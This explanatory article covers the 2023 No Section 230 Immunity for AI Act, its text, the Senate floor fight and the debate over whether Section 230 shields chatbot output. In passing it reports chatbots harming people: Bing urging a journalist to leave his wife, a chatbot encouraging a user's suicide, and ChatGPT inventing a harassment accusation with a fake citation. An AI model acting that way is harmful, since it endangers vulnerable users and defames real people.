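# The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act: Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 bill on lawsuits over generative AI

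## What would the bill have changed in Section 230?

The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) was a US Senate bill about lawsuits over generative AI, which includes systems such as ChatGPT that write text or make images on request. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 14 June 2023. It would have amended Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites and other online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Companies could no longer have relied on that protection in cases about their own use or supply of generative AI. Congress never passed the bill. It would have added only one exception and one definition, so most of its meaning depends on the rest of Section 230.

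### The 1996 law

American defamation law treats publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper that prints a libel is liable as if it had made the statement itself, but a bookshop or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, about the libel. In 1991 a federal trial court treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a distributor because the company had little control over what appeared there.

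A competitor, Prodigy, fared worse four years later. Someone had written on Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed criminal fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for libel. Prodigy argued that its members posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. But it had promoted itself as a family-oriented network, used software to screen posts for offensive language, and let "Board Leaders" delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the New York trial judge Stuart Ain held that this "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control made Prodigy a publisher.

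This gave services an incentive to remove nothing, since removing some bad posts made them liable for the ones they missed. Ain noted in his opinion that a bill then before Congress might override the decision, and Congress did override it in 1996. The lawmakers' official report on the final text named overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of Section 230's specific purposes, according to *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), an overview from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

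Section 230's central rule, in subsection (c)(1), forbids courts to treat a company that runs an "interactive computer service", or a person who uses one, as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". Courts read "interactive computer service" broadly to include Google, Facebook and Amazon, as well as web hosts and libraries. An "information content provider" is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of a piece of online information. A company can be both, in which case it is protected for its users' posts but not for what it writes itself.

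Brannon and Holmes explain that when a defendant invokes (c)(1), courts ask whether the defendant is a provider or user of an interactive computer service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether the information came from someone else. If the answer to any of these is no, (c)(1) does not protect the defendant.

Most of the hard cases depend on where the information came from. Many courts decide them by whether the service contributed to what makes the content unlawful, which is called the material contribution test. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the test with a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com. The site kept its protection for an open text box in which people described the roommate they wanted, but lost it for search and email systems it had designed to limit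 listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

Courts have applied (c)(1) well beyond the facts of *Stratton Oakmont*. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a prankster posted advertisements for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number on them. Zeran complained to AOL, but similar advertisements kept appearing, and he sued. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the suit even though AOL had known about the posts. The ruling meant that Section 230 blocked liability based on notice, the kind a newsstand faces, as well as the kind a newspaper faces.

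A separate provision, (c)(2)(A), protects a service that in good faith removes or restricts material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Courts have also applied (c)(1), which has no good-faith condition, to decisions to take content down.

Subsection (e) then lists the areas of law that Section 230 leaves alone:

- federal criminal law;
- intellectual property law, including copyright;
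- state law that is consistent with Section 230 (inconsistent state law gives way);
- the federal law on wiretapping and electronic eavesdropping, and similar state laws;
- certain civil claims and state charges over sex trafficking and prostitution, which Congress added in 2018.

### The text of S. 1993

The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) would have added a sixth item to this list, as subsection (e)(6). Its opening follows the 2018 exception almost word for word, providing that nothing in Section 230, "other than subsection (c)(2)(A)", shall "impair or limit" the cases that the exception describes. The 2018 exception depends on violations of particular criminal statutes, and the other existing exceptions are also each limited to a body of law. The new one would have been much broader, covering "any claim in a civil action or charge in a criminal prosecution" under federal or state law if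 the defendant provided an interactive computer service and the case involved generative AI.

The bill would have affected ordinary civil suits, such as those for defamation or negligence, and state criminal charges. It would not have changed federal prosecutions or copyright claims, because Section 230 already provides no defense against them.

Under the carve-out for (c)(2)(A), an AI company could still have defended a good-faith decision to block objectionable material. But a platform that used a generative model to moderate posts, and was sued for removing one, could no longer have relied on (c)(1) and would have had to meet the good-faith condition. The carve-out also omits (c)(2)(B), which protects companies that supply others with filtering tools. On a literal reading, the maker of a parental filter that runs on a generative model would have lost that protection. The sponsors may not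 have intended this, as they seem to have taken the wording from the 2018 exception, which has the same gap.

The bill is broad mainly because its exception applies if the conduct behind the claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". "Provision" covers a company that offers a chatbot or image generator to the public, and "use" covers a company that runs such a system inside another product. "Involves" sets no threshold, so the exception can apply even if the AI didn't write the harmful words or make them worse.

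Suppose a restaurant-review site uses a language model to correct the grammar of customers' reviews, and the model fixes a comma in a review that falsely accuses a chef of poisoning people. Under existing law the site would probably keep its protection, since a federal appeals court held in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* that Google did not lose its immunity by making small automated edits to other people's text. Under S. 1993 the chef could argue that the site's conduct "involves the use" of generative AI, and the site would have no obvious rebuttal in the bill's text. Within two days, lawyers at Proskauer Rose wrote in the National Law Review's *Generative AI Providers Subject to Reduced CDA Immunity Under Proposed Legislation* (2023) that the exception seemed to reach any service with generative AI built in, perhaps beyond what the drafters meant. This breadth later became one of opponents' main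 objections.

The clause's last words narrow it by requiring that the use or provision of AI be "by the interactive computer service". If someone makes a fake image with one company's tool and posts it on an unrelated forum, the forum appears to keep its protection because it neither used nor provided the AI, while the toolmaker loses any protection it had. A federal appeals court read the 2018 exception in a similar way in *Does v. Reddit* (2022), holding that the conduct underlying a claim must be the website's own, so wrongdoing by users was not enough. A company that runs both the image generator and the social network where the image spreads would be in a weaker position than the forum, because it did provide the AI.

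The exception would also have covered only claims against providers. Section 230 protects users of online services too, so a person who reposted a chatbot's answer would have kept whatever protection the law gives people who pass on others' words.

The bill's second clause defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. The definition depends on what a system can do, not how it was used in a particular case, so a language model that a company uses only to sort complaints would still count. The bill does not define "novel." The word "and" could suggest that a system must produce every listed medium, which would have excluded a text-only chatbot, though a court would be unlikely to read it that way given the bill's purpose. The bill also has no effective date or rule for past conduct.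 The 2018 amendment had both, and Congress expressly applied its exception to conduct before its enactment.

### Would the bill have let people sue?

The idea behind the bill came up at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, seemed puzzled and replied, "Can't people sue us?" (Gizmodo, *Altman Asks Lawmakers If ChatGPT Users Can Sue Him*).

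Altman had a point, since anyone can file a lawsuit. But to win, a plaintiff needs a cause of action, a legal ground such as defamation, negligence or product liability. Section 230 gives defendants a defense against some causes of action but creates none. S. 1993 would have removed that defense in AI cases without creating new duties for AI companies, new kinds of claims or damages. Removing immunity "will not necessarily result" in liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), because a plaintiff must still prove that the conduct violated some other law.

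The bill's text did not create a separate right to sue AI companies, though its sponsors described it more generously. Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023) said it would "empower Americans harmed by generative AI models to sue AI companies", and gave deepfakes, lifelike false images of real people, as its example of the harm. Axios' *First look* listed this as a feature of the bill, separate from the loss of immunity. A person whose face appears in a deepfake would still have needed a state privacy law, a defamation claim or something similar, and if the state's law offered nothing, S. 1993 would not have helped. The press release is right only in a practical sense, because a lawyer is more willing to take a case when the defendant cannot have it thrown out on immunity at the start. Hawley came closer to the text that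 December, when he said the bill meant that big companies "can be liable like any other company", in Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023).

The two senators proposed new rights to sue in a separate framework for a wider AI law, which they announced on 8 September 2023. They called for "private rights of action" against companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms. The version that Senator Blumenthal's office published lists "clarifying that Section 230 does not apply to A.I." as a separate item. The framework also proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Of these proposals, S. 1993 contained only the Section 230 change.

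The sponsors also used the word "clarifying" for S. 1993, although the bill's official title begins "To waive immunity". Which word fits depends on whether AI companies have the immunity in the first place. National Law Review raised that question in June 2023, and it was still unsettled in February 2026, when *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), a one-page brief from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, called it a "grey area".

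### One case, before and after

Suppose a chatbot names a man and falsely tells a user that he was convicted of theft. The man finds out and sues the chatbot's maker for defamation.

Under existing law, the company can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at the start because the complaint, even if true, gives no right to relief. Section 230 helps a defendant most at this stage. Brannon and Holmes cite a study of the law's first 13 years in which almost all the federal decisions came at this stage or at summary judgment, before any trial. The chatbot is an interactive computer service, and a defamation claim plainly treats the company as a publisher or speaker, so the two sides would argue about where the information came from. The company would point to the user's prompt and to the mass of other people's writing used to train the model. The man would answer that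 nobody had ever called him a thief until the chatbot did. If the judge accepts the company's view, the case ends; otherwise it continues as an ordinary defamation suit.

Under S. 1993, the company could not use that argument. Subsection (c)(1) would not protect it, because it provides a system that can generate novel text and the claim concerns what the system wrote. The man would still have to prove that the statement was false and about him, that it reached at least one other person, that the company was at fault (if he is a private person, this usually means showing it was at least careless) and, in many cases, that the statement harmed him. The company could respond that it warned users about errors, or that the one person who read the answer did not believe it.

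The bill would have mattered more if the chatbot had searched the web and accurately repeated a blogger's false accusation. Someone else would then have written the harmful words, and the company would look much more like a search engine showing a snippet, which courts have protected. Existing law gives the company a fair chance of getting the lawsuit dismissed, and S. 1993 would have removed that chance. If the chatbot invented the conviction, the man might have defeated the Section 230 defense without a new statute.

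The bill would have left some protections in place. If the user posted the answer on an unrelated social network, the network could still invoke (c)(1). If the company responded by blocking all answers about the man, and someone sued over the block, the company could still plead good faith under (c)(2)(A).

### What became of the bill

The Senate referred S. 1993 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced. The official bill record on GovInfo (2023), the federal government's publishing site, shows Blumenthal as the only cosponsor and no action after the referral. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill based on the September framework by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). On 13 December, Hawley tried to pass S. 1993 on its own by unanimous consent, which needs no recorded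 vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas objected. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

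## Why did Cruz and the tech groups oppose it?

Cruz objected that the Senate had not studied the bill, and that the bill would expose American AI companies to too many lawsuits while they competed with China. A coalition of tech and civil liberties groups had written to Senate leaders two days earlier. The groups worried more about the bill's wording, which they thought would remove protection from ordinary websites with some AI built in.

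### The exchange on the Senate floor

Hawley seems to have first tried to pass the bill by "hotline", in which Senate leaders ask every senator's office whether anyone objects to passing a bill without debate. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, a post on a technology policy blog that strongly defends Section 230, mentions rumors of two such attempts in the week before his floor request. On 13 December 2023, he asked the Senate on the floor to take S. 1993 away from the Commerce Committee and pass it immediately.

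Hawley's speech, printed in full in the Congressional Record, was mostly about children. He said technology companies were the only ones "absolutely immune for anything and everything they do". He said Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told a journalist that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Another chatbot, he said, had asked a user why, if he wanted to die, he hadn't done it sooner, and the man killed himself. Hawley also said that 58 percent of children had used generative AI in the past year, and that almost 30 percent had turned to it for anxiety or other mental health issues.

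He compared these companies with Johnson & Johnson, which he said had stopped putting asbestos in baby powder because people sued. The company denies that its powder contained any. He argued that parents should have the same power over AI companies, and that the bill would give it to them without new regulation.

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, first objected that the committee had not debated the bill, heard testimony about it or held a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it. The committee had sent 22 other bills to the full Senate in the usual way.

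Cruz wanted to keep America's lead in AI investment. He said investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI startups that year, over twice as much as in the rest of the world combined and 14 times as much as in Chinese AI companies.

Cruz conceded that "section 230 is too broad", but he wanted narrower changes. His model was the 2017 sex-trafficking bill he had cosponsored, which led to the 2018 exception whose wording S. 1993 borrowed. The 2017 bill had gone through extensive committee debate, gained 70 Senate cosponsors and drawn only two "no" votes. Cruz feared that repealing large parts of Section 230 would lead to more censorship, and he preferred to take immunity away from companies when they censored people. He offered to work with Hawley on a different approach, and then objected.

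That one objection stopped the bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) reported that day. The Senate never voted on S. 1993, so reports that it voted the bill down are wrong. Nobody knows how a vote would have gone. Techdirt had heard that Rand Paul, another Republican, might object, but that no Democrat wanted to. Even without an objection, the bill would still have needed to pass the House and get the president's signature.

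Hawley then recalled Cruz saying at a Judiciary Committee hearing that, instead of finding a thousand ways to regulate big tech companies, Congress might do best to let people take them to court. He asked Cruz why AI would be any different.

Cruz said he was still "quite open" to using liability against big tech companies in a focused way, but that "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on every technology company over AI was not prudent. Hawley replied that treating these companies like any others was itself a focused approach. He said parents might win or lose, but they could at least go to court.

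Cruz never said which claims against AI companies he would allow. He distinguished AI from social media on economic grounds, because he wanted America to lead in AI. His comparison with the sex-trafficking law was more useful, because that law's exception to Section 230 is far narrower than the one in S. 1993.

### Could parents really not sue?

Hawley said that parents could do nothing in court if a chatbot had recommended suicide to their child, because the government gives the companies immunity. But earlier in the same speech, he said he had asked every company witness at that year's Judiciary Committee hearings whether Section 230 covered their AI, and all of them had said no.

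Hawley's claim about the parents is hard to reconcile with the companies' answer to the Senate. If the companies were right, Section 230 was not keeping those parents out of court, and the bill would have done little for them. Hawley's next line, "let's put that to the test", suggests that he expected the companies to change their position once someone sued. If so, the bill would have held them to their original position. That is a reasonable argument for passing it, but it doesn't show that parents had no recourse. They could sue, though they might face a Section 230 defense that no court had yet ruled on.

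Techdirt asked what cause of action the journalist in Hawley's example could have had against Microsoft. S. 1993 would not have created one. Techdirt also pointed out that the journalist had prodded the chatbot at length before it gave those answers. The suicide case fits existing law better, since families can bring wrongful death claims based on negligence or a defective product. Even so, Techdirt thought it "a huge leap" to hold a chatbot responsible. Hawley also complained that people could not sue social media companies for breaking their own terms of service when they removed posts. S. 1993 would have affected those suits only where a platform's generative AI was involved.

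Congress has also given other industries special protection, limiting lawsuits against vaccine makers since 1986 and against gun makers since 2005. Section 230 protects small websites and individual users as well as technology companies.

A law meant to settle doubts about immunity can also strengthen a company's claim that it was immune before. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, raised this concern in March 2026 while discussing lawsuits over the design of social media. He was wary of a new statute if the existing one already let those suits proceed, because passing it might concede that the companies had been immune. S. 1993 carried the same risk. Its official title referred to waiving immunity and its text had no rule for past conduct, so an AI company could have cited the new law as evidence that Section 230 protected everything the company did before the bill passed.

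### The coalition letter

The letter of 11 December 2023 went to Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders. The think tank TechFreedom was its contact. The copy posted online by the R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, lists ten organizations. They include the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, as well as the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group founded with the Koch brothers' support. The Copia Institute, run by Techdirt's founder, also signed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2023), a trade group, announced a day later that it had joined. It is not on R Street's copy, so the list probably grew.

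The signatories' main complaint was that S. 1993 would apply even if AI had nothing to do with what made the content illegal. They argued that a social network could become liable for all its users' posts because it offered predictive text. They also wrote that the bill would cut short the debate over whether Section 230 covers AI output. They did not claim that it does, and wrote that courts had not ruled on the question and that even Section 230's supporters disagreed about it.

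That goes further than the bill's text. The word "capable" in the definition determines which systems count as generative AI, but a plaintiff would also have to show that the conduct behind the claim involved the platform's use or provision of such a system. If someone wrote a libelous post without AI, and the platform used no AI in handling it, the platform would keep its protection even if it offered a chatbot on another page.

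In practice, though, the platform might struggle to get the case dismissed early, because a plaintiff could allege that AI was involved and force the platform to investigate. The letter pointed out that a platform often can't tell whether a post came from its own AI, because users save AI output and paste it in later. It quoted an appeals court's warning about "death by ten thousand duck-bites", meaning many small lawsuits that together ruin a company even if it wins them.

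Daphne Keller, a Stanford expert on platform law and a former Google lawyer, told the Senate in 2026 about Veoh, a video site similar to YouTube that won its lawsuit but went bankrupt in the process. That case was about copyright, which Section 230 does not cover, but it shows why smaller companies care about early dismissal.

The letter also warned about state laws. In March 2023, a Texas legislator proposed making it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion drugs, and letting people sue online services that gave Texans access to it. Section 230 would have blocked such a law. The letter argued that under S. 1993, Texas could have enforced it against any service that offered generative AI tools. That claim is too broad for the reason given earlier, but a chatbot that answered a question about abortion pills would clearly have been exposed to liability. Its maker would have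 had to rely on a First Amendment defense, which usually takes longer and costs more to litigate than a Section 230 defense.

The signatories were also concerned that platforms using generative AI to moderate content would have had only the good-faith defense. They asked how anyone could prove an AI system's good faith, and suspected that the sponsors wanted this result. Hawley's speech two days later gives that suspicion some support, since he complained at length that people could not sue platforms for censoring them.

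The letter is less convincing when it describes a malicious user who tricks ChatGPT into writing a libel and then reposts it. According to the letter, OpenAI would face the lawsuit while the user would be immune, because the bill removed protection only from services. But Section 230 protects users only for information that someone else provided. A user who tricked the chatbot into writing the libel is at least partly responsible for creating it, so a court would have good reason to deny that user immunity. Someone who innocently shared the chatbot's answer would have a better claim to immunity.

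### Autocorrect, photo editing and search

The letter and CCIA both said the bill would cover predictive text, and the letter said it would also cover autocorrect. Whether the bill covers such a tool depends on how the tool works and who runs it. A traditional spellchecker that picks words from a dictionary hardly generates "novel text", whereas a writing assistant built on a language model does. The AI must also belong to the defendant. Autocorrect usually runs in a phone's own keyboard, so a forum would not lose protection for a post typed on a phone. A social network with its own AI writing assistant would lose protection for posts the assistant helped to write.

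The R Street Institute's *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* gives the example of a blackmailer who alters a compromising picture with Generative Fill, an Adobe Photoshop feature that adds AI-made content to images. Generative Fill fits the bill's definition of generative AI, so Adobe could not use Section 230 if the victim sued. Adobe would still have other good defenses, because blackmail requires a threat and Adobe neither made one nor knew about it.

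Several of R Street's ten examples wrongly treat losing immunity as being liable. In one, R Street says Google would be liable for tax fraud if its Gemini model corrected the grammar in a false federal tax return. Section 230 already provides no defense to federal crimes, and tax fraud requires intent, so the bill would have changed nothing. In another, R Street says phone makers could be liable for every picture because AI now helps phone cameras process images. A camera that works entirely on the phone is probably not an interactive computer service, in which case neither Section 230 nor the bill's exception applies to it.

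The list's best example is Grammarly, an online writing tool, rewriting an article that libels Taylor Swift. Grammarly's AI would have worked directly on the harmful words, so under the bill the company would have lost a defense it might need. It could still argue that it returned the text only to its author and did not know the story was false.

On the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warned in *Lawmakers’ Rush to Introduce AI Regulation Produces Poorly Drafted Legislation* that it would "jeopardize" search engines and content recommendations. A search engine that writes AI summaries would clearly be using generative AI. An ordinary list of links might also count, depending on the software that produces it. If the engine ranks pages with a language model that could also write text, someone defamed on one of those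 pages could argue that the ranking "involves the use" of generative AI. The engine might then lose its protection for linking to another person's words, one of the main things Section 230 protects.

NetChoice also called the definition circular, but it quoted a shortened version that left out "novel" and the reference to prompts. The full definition isn't circular, though it leaves "artificial intelligence" undefined.

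Supporters had a good answer to the more alarming examples, which was that a plaintiff would still have to prove a case under some other law. They had less to say about the drafting, and on the floor Hawley did not address autocorrect, search or moderation. An amendment limiting the exception to cases where the AI helped make the content unlawful would have met much of the letter's objection. Senators would normally make such a change in a markup, so Cruz's complaint about procedure mattered to the bill's substance. The narrower bill would have been close to the material contribution test, but it could still have required courts to treat an AI system's output as the company's own contribution.

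### Would it have hurt American AI?

The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* made the economic argument at greater length than Cruz. It credited Section 230 with much of the growth of the American digital economy, which accounted for 10.3 percent of US economic output in 2021. It also noted that China had new models from DeepSeek and 01.AI, and had 227 of the world's 500 most powerful commercial computers, while the United States had 118. It argued that AI companies "could not operate at all" if they were liable for everything users tricked their models into writing.

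These figures don't show what the bill would have done. American internet companies grew up under Section 230, but it protected them from lawsuits over what their users wrote, and nobody knew whether it also covered what a language model writes. Investors put the $38 billion Cruz cited into AI startups that same year, while the question was still open. By Hawley's account, the companies were telling the Senate at the time that they were not covered, so the investment evidently didn't depend on guaranteed immunity. A wave of lawsuits could still have hurt smaller companies, which are less able than Google or Microsoft to afford long cases.

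Supporters of liability want companies to bear this cost. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who represents families suing social media and AI companies, told the Senate in 2026 that companies would change dangerous designs only when they had to pay for the harm. His firm makes its money from such cases, but economists make the same argument about accidents in general. The argument is weaker for harms that a company cannot prevent at a reasonable price, such as libel that a chatbot writes only after a user has repeatedly reworded a request.

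### What Congress did next

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would create a right to sue AI developers in federal court. Individuals, and state and federal attorneys general, could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product or unreasonably dangerous defects. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, praised the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

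The AI LEAD Act does not mention Section 230. Unlike S. 1993, it would create a claim but would not expressly remove a defense. A developer sued under it could try to invoke Section 230, and a court would have to decide whether Section 230 barred the claim. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists it only as introduced.

Other proposals would repeal Section 230. On 17 December 2025 Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *To repeal section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2025) with Durbin, Hawley, Blumenthal and six other senators. Five Republicans and five Democrats sponsored it. The bill would repeal the whole law two years after enactment, according to Senator Durbin's office (2025). It went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired, and had not reached the Senate floor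 by spring 2026, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the sponsors, also included a repeal after two years in her draft of a wider AI law, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

A House bill from 1 December 2025 came closer to S. 1993. It would exclude AI-generated content from Section 230 immunity, according to *Deepfake Liability Act*, a page by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult entertainment industry's trade group. To keep their remaining protection, platforms would also need a reasonable process for dealing with cyberstalking and violations of intimate privacy.

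On 18 March 2026, Cruz held a hearing for Section 230's thirtieth anniversary. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Liability or Deniability?* (2026) lists four witnesses, including Keller and Bergman. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) notes that Cruz had once called for total repeal, but he now said that a full repeal or sunset would lead platforms to censor more. He preferred laws like his Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes, and doesn't change Section 230. Most senators at the hearing opposed full repeal but showed little agreement on what to change.

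Several senators asked about AI, and none of the four witnesses argued that Section 230 should protect a chatbot's own output. One witness, Brad Carson, is a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he urged Congress to pass "Legislation introduced by Senators Hawley and Durbin" that would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI.

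Carson did not name the bill. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors match his description, but neither its text nor Durbin and Hawley's summary in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* contains the provision he described. He may have been thinking of S. 1993, which fits his description but came from Hawley and Blumenthal and had expired. Hawley and Durbin both sponsor the repeal bill, but it would end Section 230 for everyone.

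By September 2026 Cruz was negotiating a different AI bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published the bill's text. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the House was about to leave until after the November election and that its speaker had signaled it would not act on AI before then.

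At the end of September Hawley announced another bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design when their agents hack into other systems. Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee he chaired stressed competition with China instead, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills, and Section 230 still had no exception for AI.

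## Does Section 230 cover AI output in the first place?

Section 230 probably doesn't cover a false accusation a chatbot makes up, but probably does cover a sentence it copies accurately from someone else's website. Lawyers disagree mostly about the answers in between. The protection applies only to "information provided by another information content provider", so a chatbot's maker loses it if the company is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing an answer. No employee of the company wrote the answer, and usually nobody outside it did either.

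### What counts as creating content

A literal reading of "in part" could remove almost all of Section 230's protection, since every website affects how its users' posts look and who sees them. Courts avoid that result through the material contribution test, under which a service loses protection if it contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The test comes from a housing case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The court found the site partly responsible for discriminatory content because its drop-down menus made people disclose characteristics such as their sex and sexual orientation. The site kept its protection for the blank comments box because it neither requested nor required discriminatory remarks there.

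A service can also fail the test when other people supplied all the information. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of *FTC v. Accusearch*, in which a website had paid outside researchers to obtain private telephone records, which it then sold. An appeals court held the site responsible for developing the records. In an April 2026 ruling against Meta, the highest court in Massachusetts asked whether a service "directly and materially contributes to what makes the content itself unlawful" (quoted by the law firm Benesch, 2026).

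People who think Section 230 covers AI output rely mainly on cases about search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Colin O'Kroley sued over a Google search result that seemed to connect him with a case of indecency with a child. The page behind the result listed his unrelated lawsuit just after that case, and Google's excerpt ran the two together. The court held that Section 230 protected Google because its automated edits had not materially contributed to the alleged libel. Two federal trial courts have also protected search engines that suggested embarrassing search terms next to a person's name. The courts reasoned that the suggestions showed only that other people had already made the connection.

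In each of these search cases, the court could identify someone else who had supplied the words. That is often impossible with a chatbot, even though a language model, like autocomplete, predicts likely next words.

### The arguments against coverage

Matt Perault, who now heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the simplest argument from the statute's text. In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, Perault (2023) wrote that it was hard to imagine a court finding that a model that drafts text on request does not "develop" that text at least in part. Twitter, by comparison, does not write its users' tweets. He made an exception for a model that only ranks search results or picks out passages to highlight. Perault didn't welcome his conclusion, because he expected lawsuits to make companies restrict their products. He suggested that Congress give them a narrow, temporary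 immunity, perhaps for two years, while researchers studied what the models produced.

Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, agree with Perault about the text. Wyden and Cox (2023) wrote in *The authors of Section 230* that the law does not protect anyone who creates content, even in part, and that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". In Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023), Cox discussed an incident in which ChatGPT falsely wrote that a named law professor had sexually harassed a student, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He said Section 230 "clearly would not protect that".

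Courts interpret the text that Congress passed and give little weight to what its drafters say about it 27 years later. Still, Cox read the immunity narrowly even though he was a director of NetChoice, some of whose members would benefit from a broader one.

Opponents of coverage also often cite Justice Neil Gorsuch, though his remarks were more tentative than these opponents suggest. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, relatives of a woman killed by ISIS terrorists sued over YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos. At the Supreme Court argument on 21 February 2023, transcribed by Tech Policy Press, Gorsuch began with a Section 230 definition that covers software tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". He suggested that a company had to do more than this to become a content provider. He said artificial intelligence "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", which would go beyond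 those functions and would not be protected. He then said "let's assume that's right" and returned to YouTube.

Perault took this to mean that language models would probably not be protected. The remark was a premise in a question to the family's lawyer, and the Court later sent the case back without interpreting Section 230. Gorsuch's starting point also helps AI companies somewhat. If digesting content is protected, a chatbot that accurately summarizes a web page has a reasonable claim to protection, and the same definition also lists translating. The family's lawyer replied that the definition covers only companies that supply access software, not websites. Justice Brett Kavanaugh was skeptical of that reading because a website could then lose its protection by doing the very things that qualified it.

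In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, an extract from his paper *Large Libel Models?*, law professor Eugene Volokh answers the claim that language models only rearrange other people's words. He points out that people get nearly all their words from others too. Section 230 generally protects someone who copies a libelous post onto a blog, but not someone who assembles a new libel from single words taken from many web pages. Volokh sees no reason to treat an AI company differently from the second person.

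Volokh adds that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue. In an ordinary Section 230 case, the victim can at least in theory sue a human author, even if the victim can't find that person or collect any money. This argument is strong when the model invented the accusation, but weaker when a user deliberately prompted the model to produce it, because the victim could then sue the user.

In his March 2026 testimony, Carson considered the company responsible "in significant measure" for the output because it selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the parameters under which it runs. These choices show that the company made the model, but Google designs its search engine too. Under the material contribution test, Carson would still have to show that the company's work contributed to what made a particular answer unlawful.

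Even Carson hesitated when a senator asked him about Elon Musk using Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, to put someone's face on a naked body. He said Musk "probably has some 230 immunity for that", according to Lima-Strong, but he opposed giving Musk that immunity and called it "an interesting legal question". Under the reasoning in Carson's written testimony, however, the image would have been the company's own content.

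A company could weaken its claim to immunity by training its chatbot to be safer. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, note that companies hire contractors to write example answers and refine a chatbot's messages. This makes a company look more like an author than relying on users' ratings would. But using contractors is also safer, since users can manipulate a model that learns only from them. Prodigy faced a similar problem in 1995, when it became liable because it had tried to moderate its message boards.

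### The arguments for coverage

Jess Miers, who then worked for the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, argued for coverage in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She wrote that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, so it works like the blank comments box on Roommates.com. She also argued that its answers consist of information other people put on the web, like Google's snippets, and that OpenAI discourages unlawful requests instead of inviting them. Replying to a reader below the article, she said the argument about remixing other people's content "isn't the strongest". She thought a stronger argument was that the user who writes the prompt creates the content.

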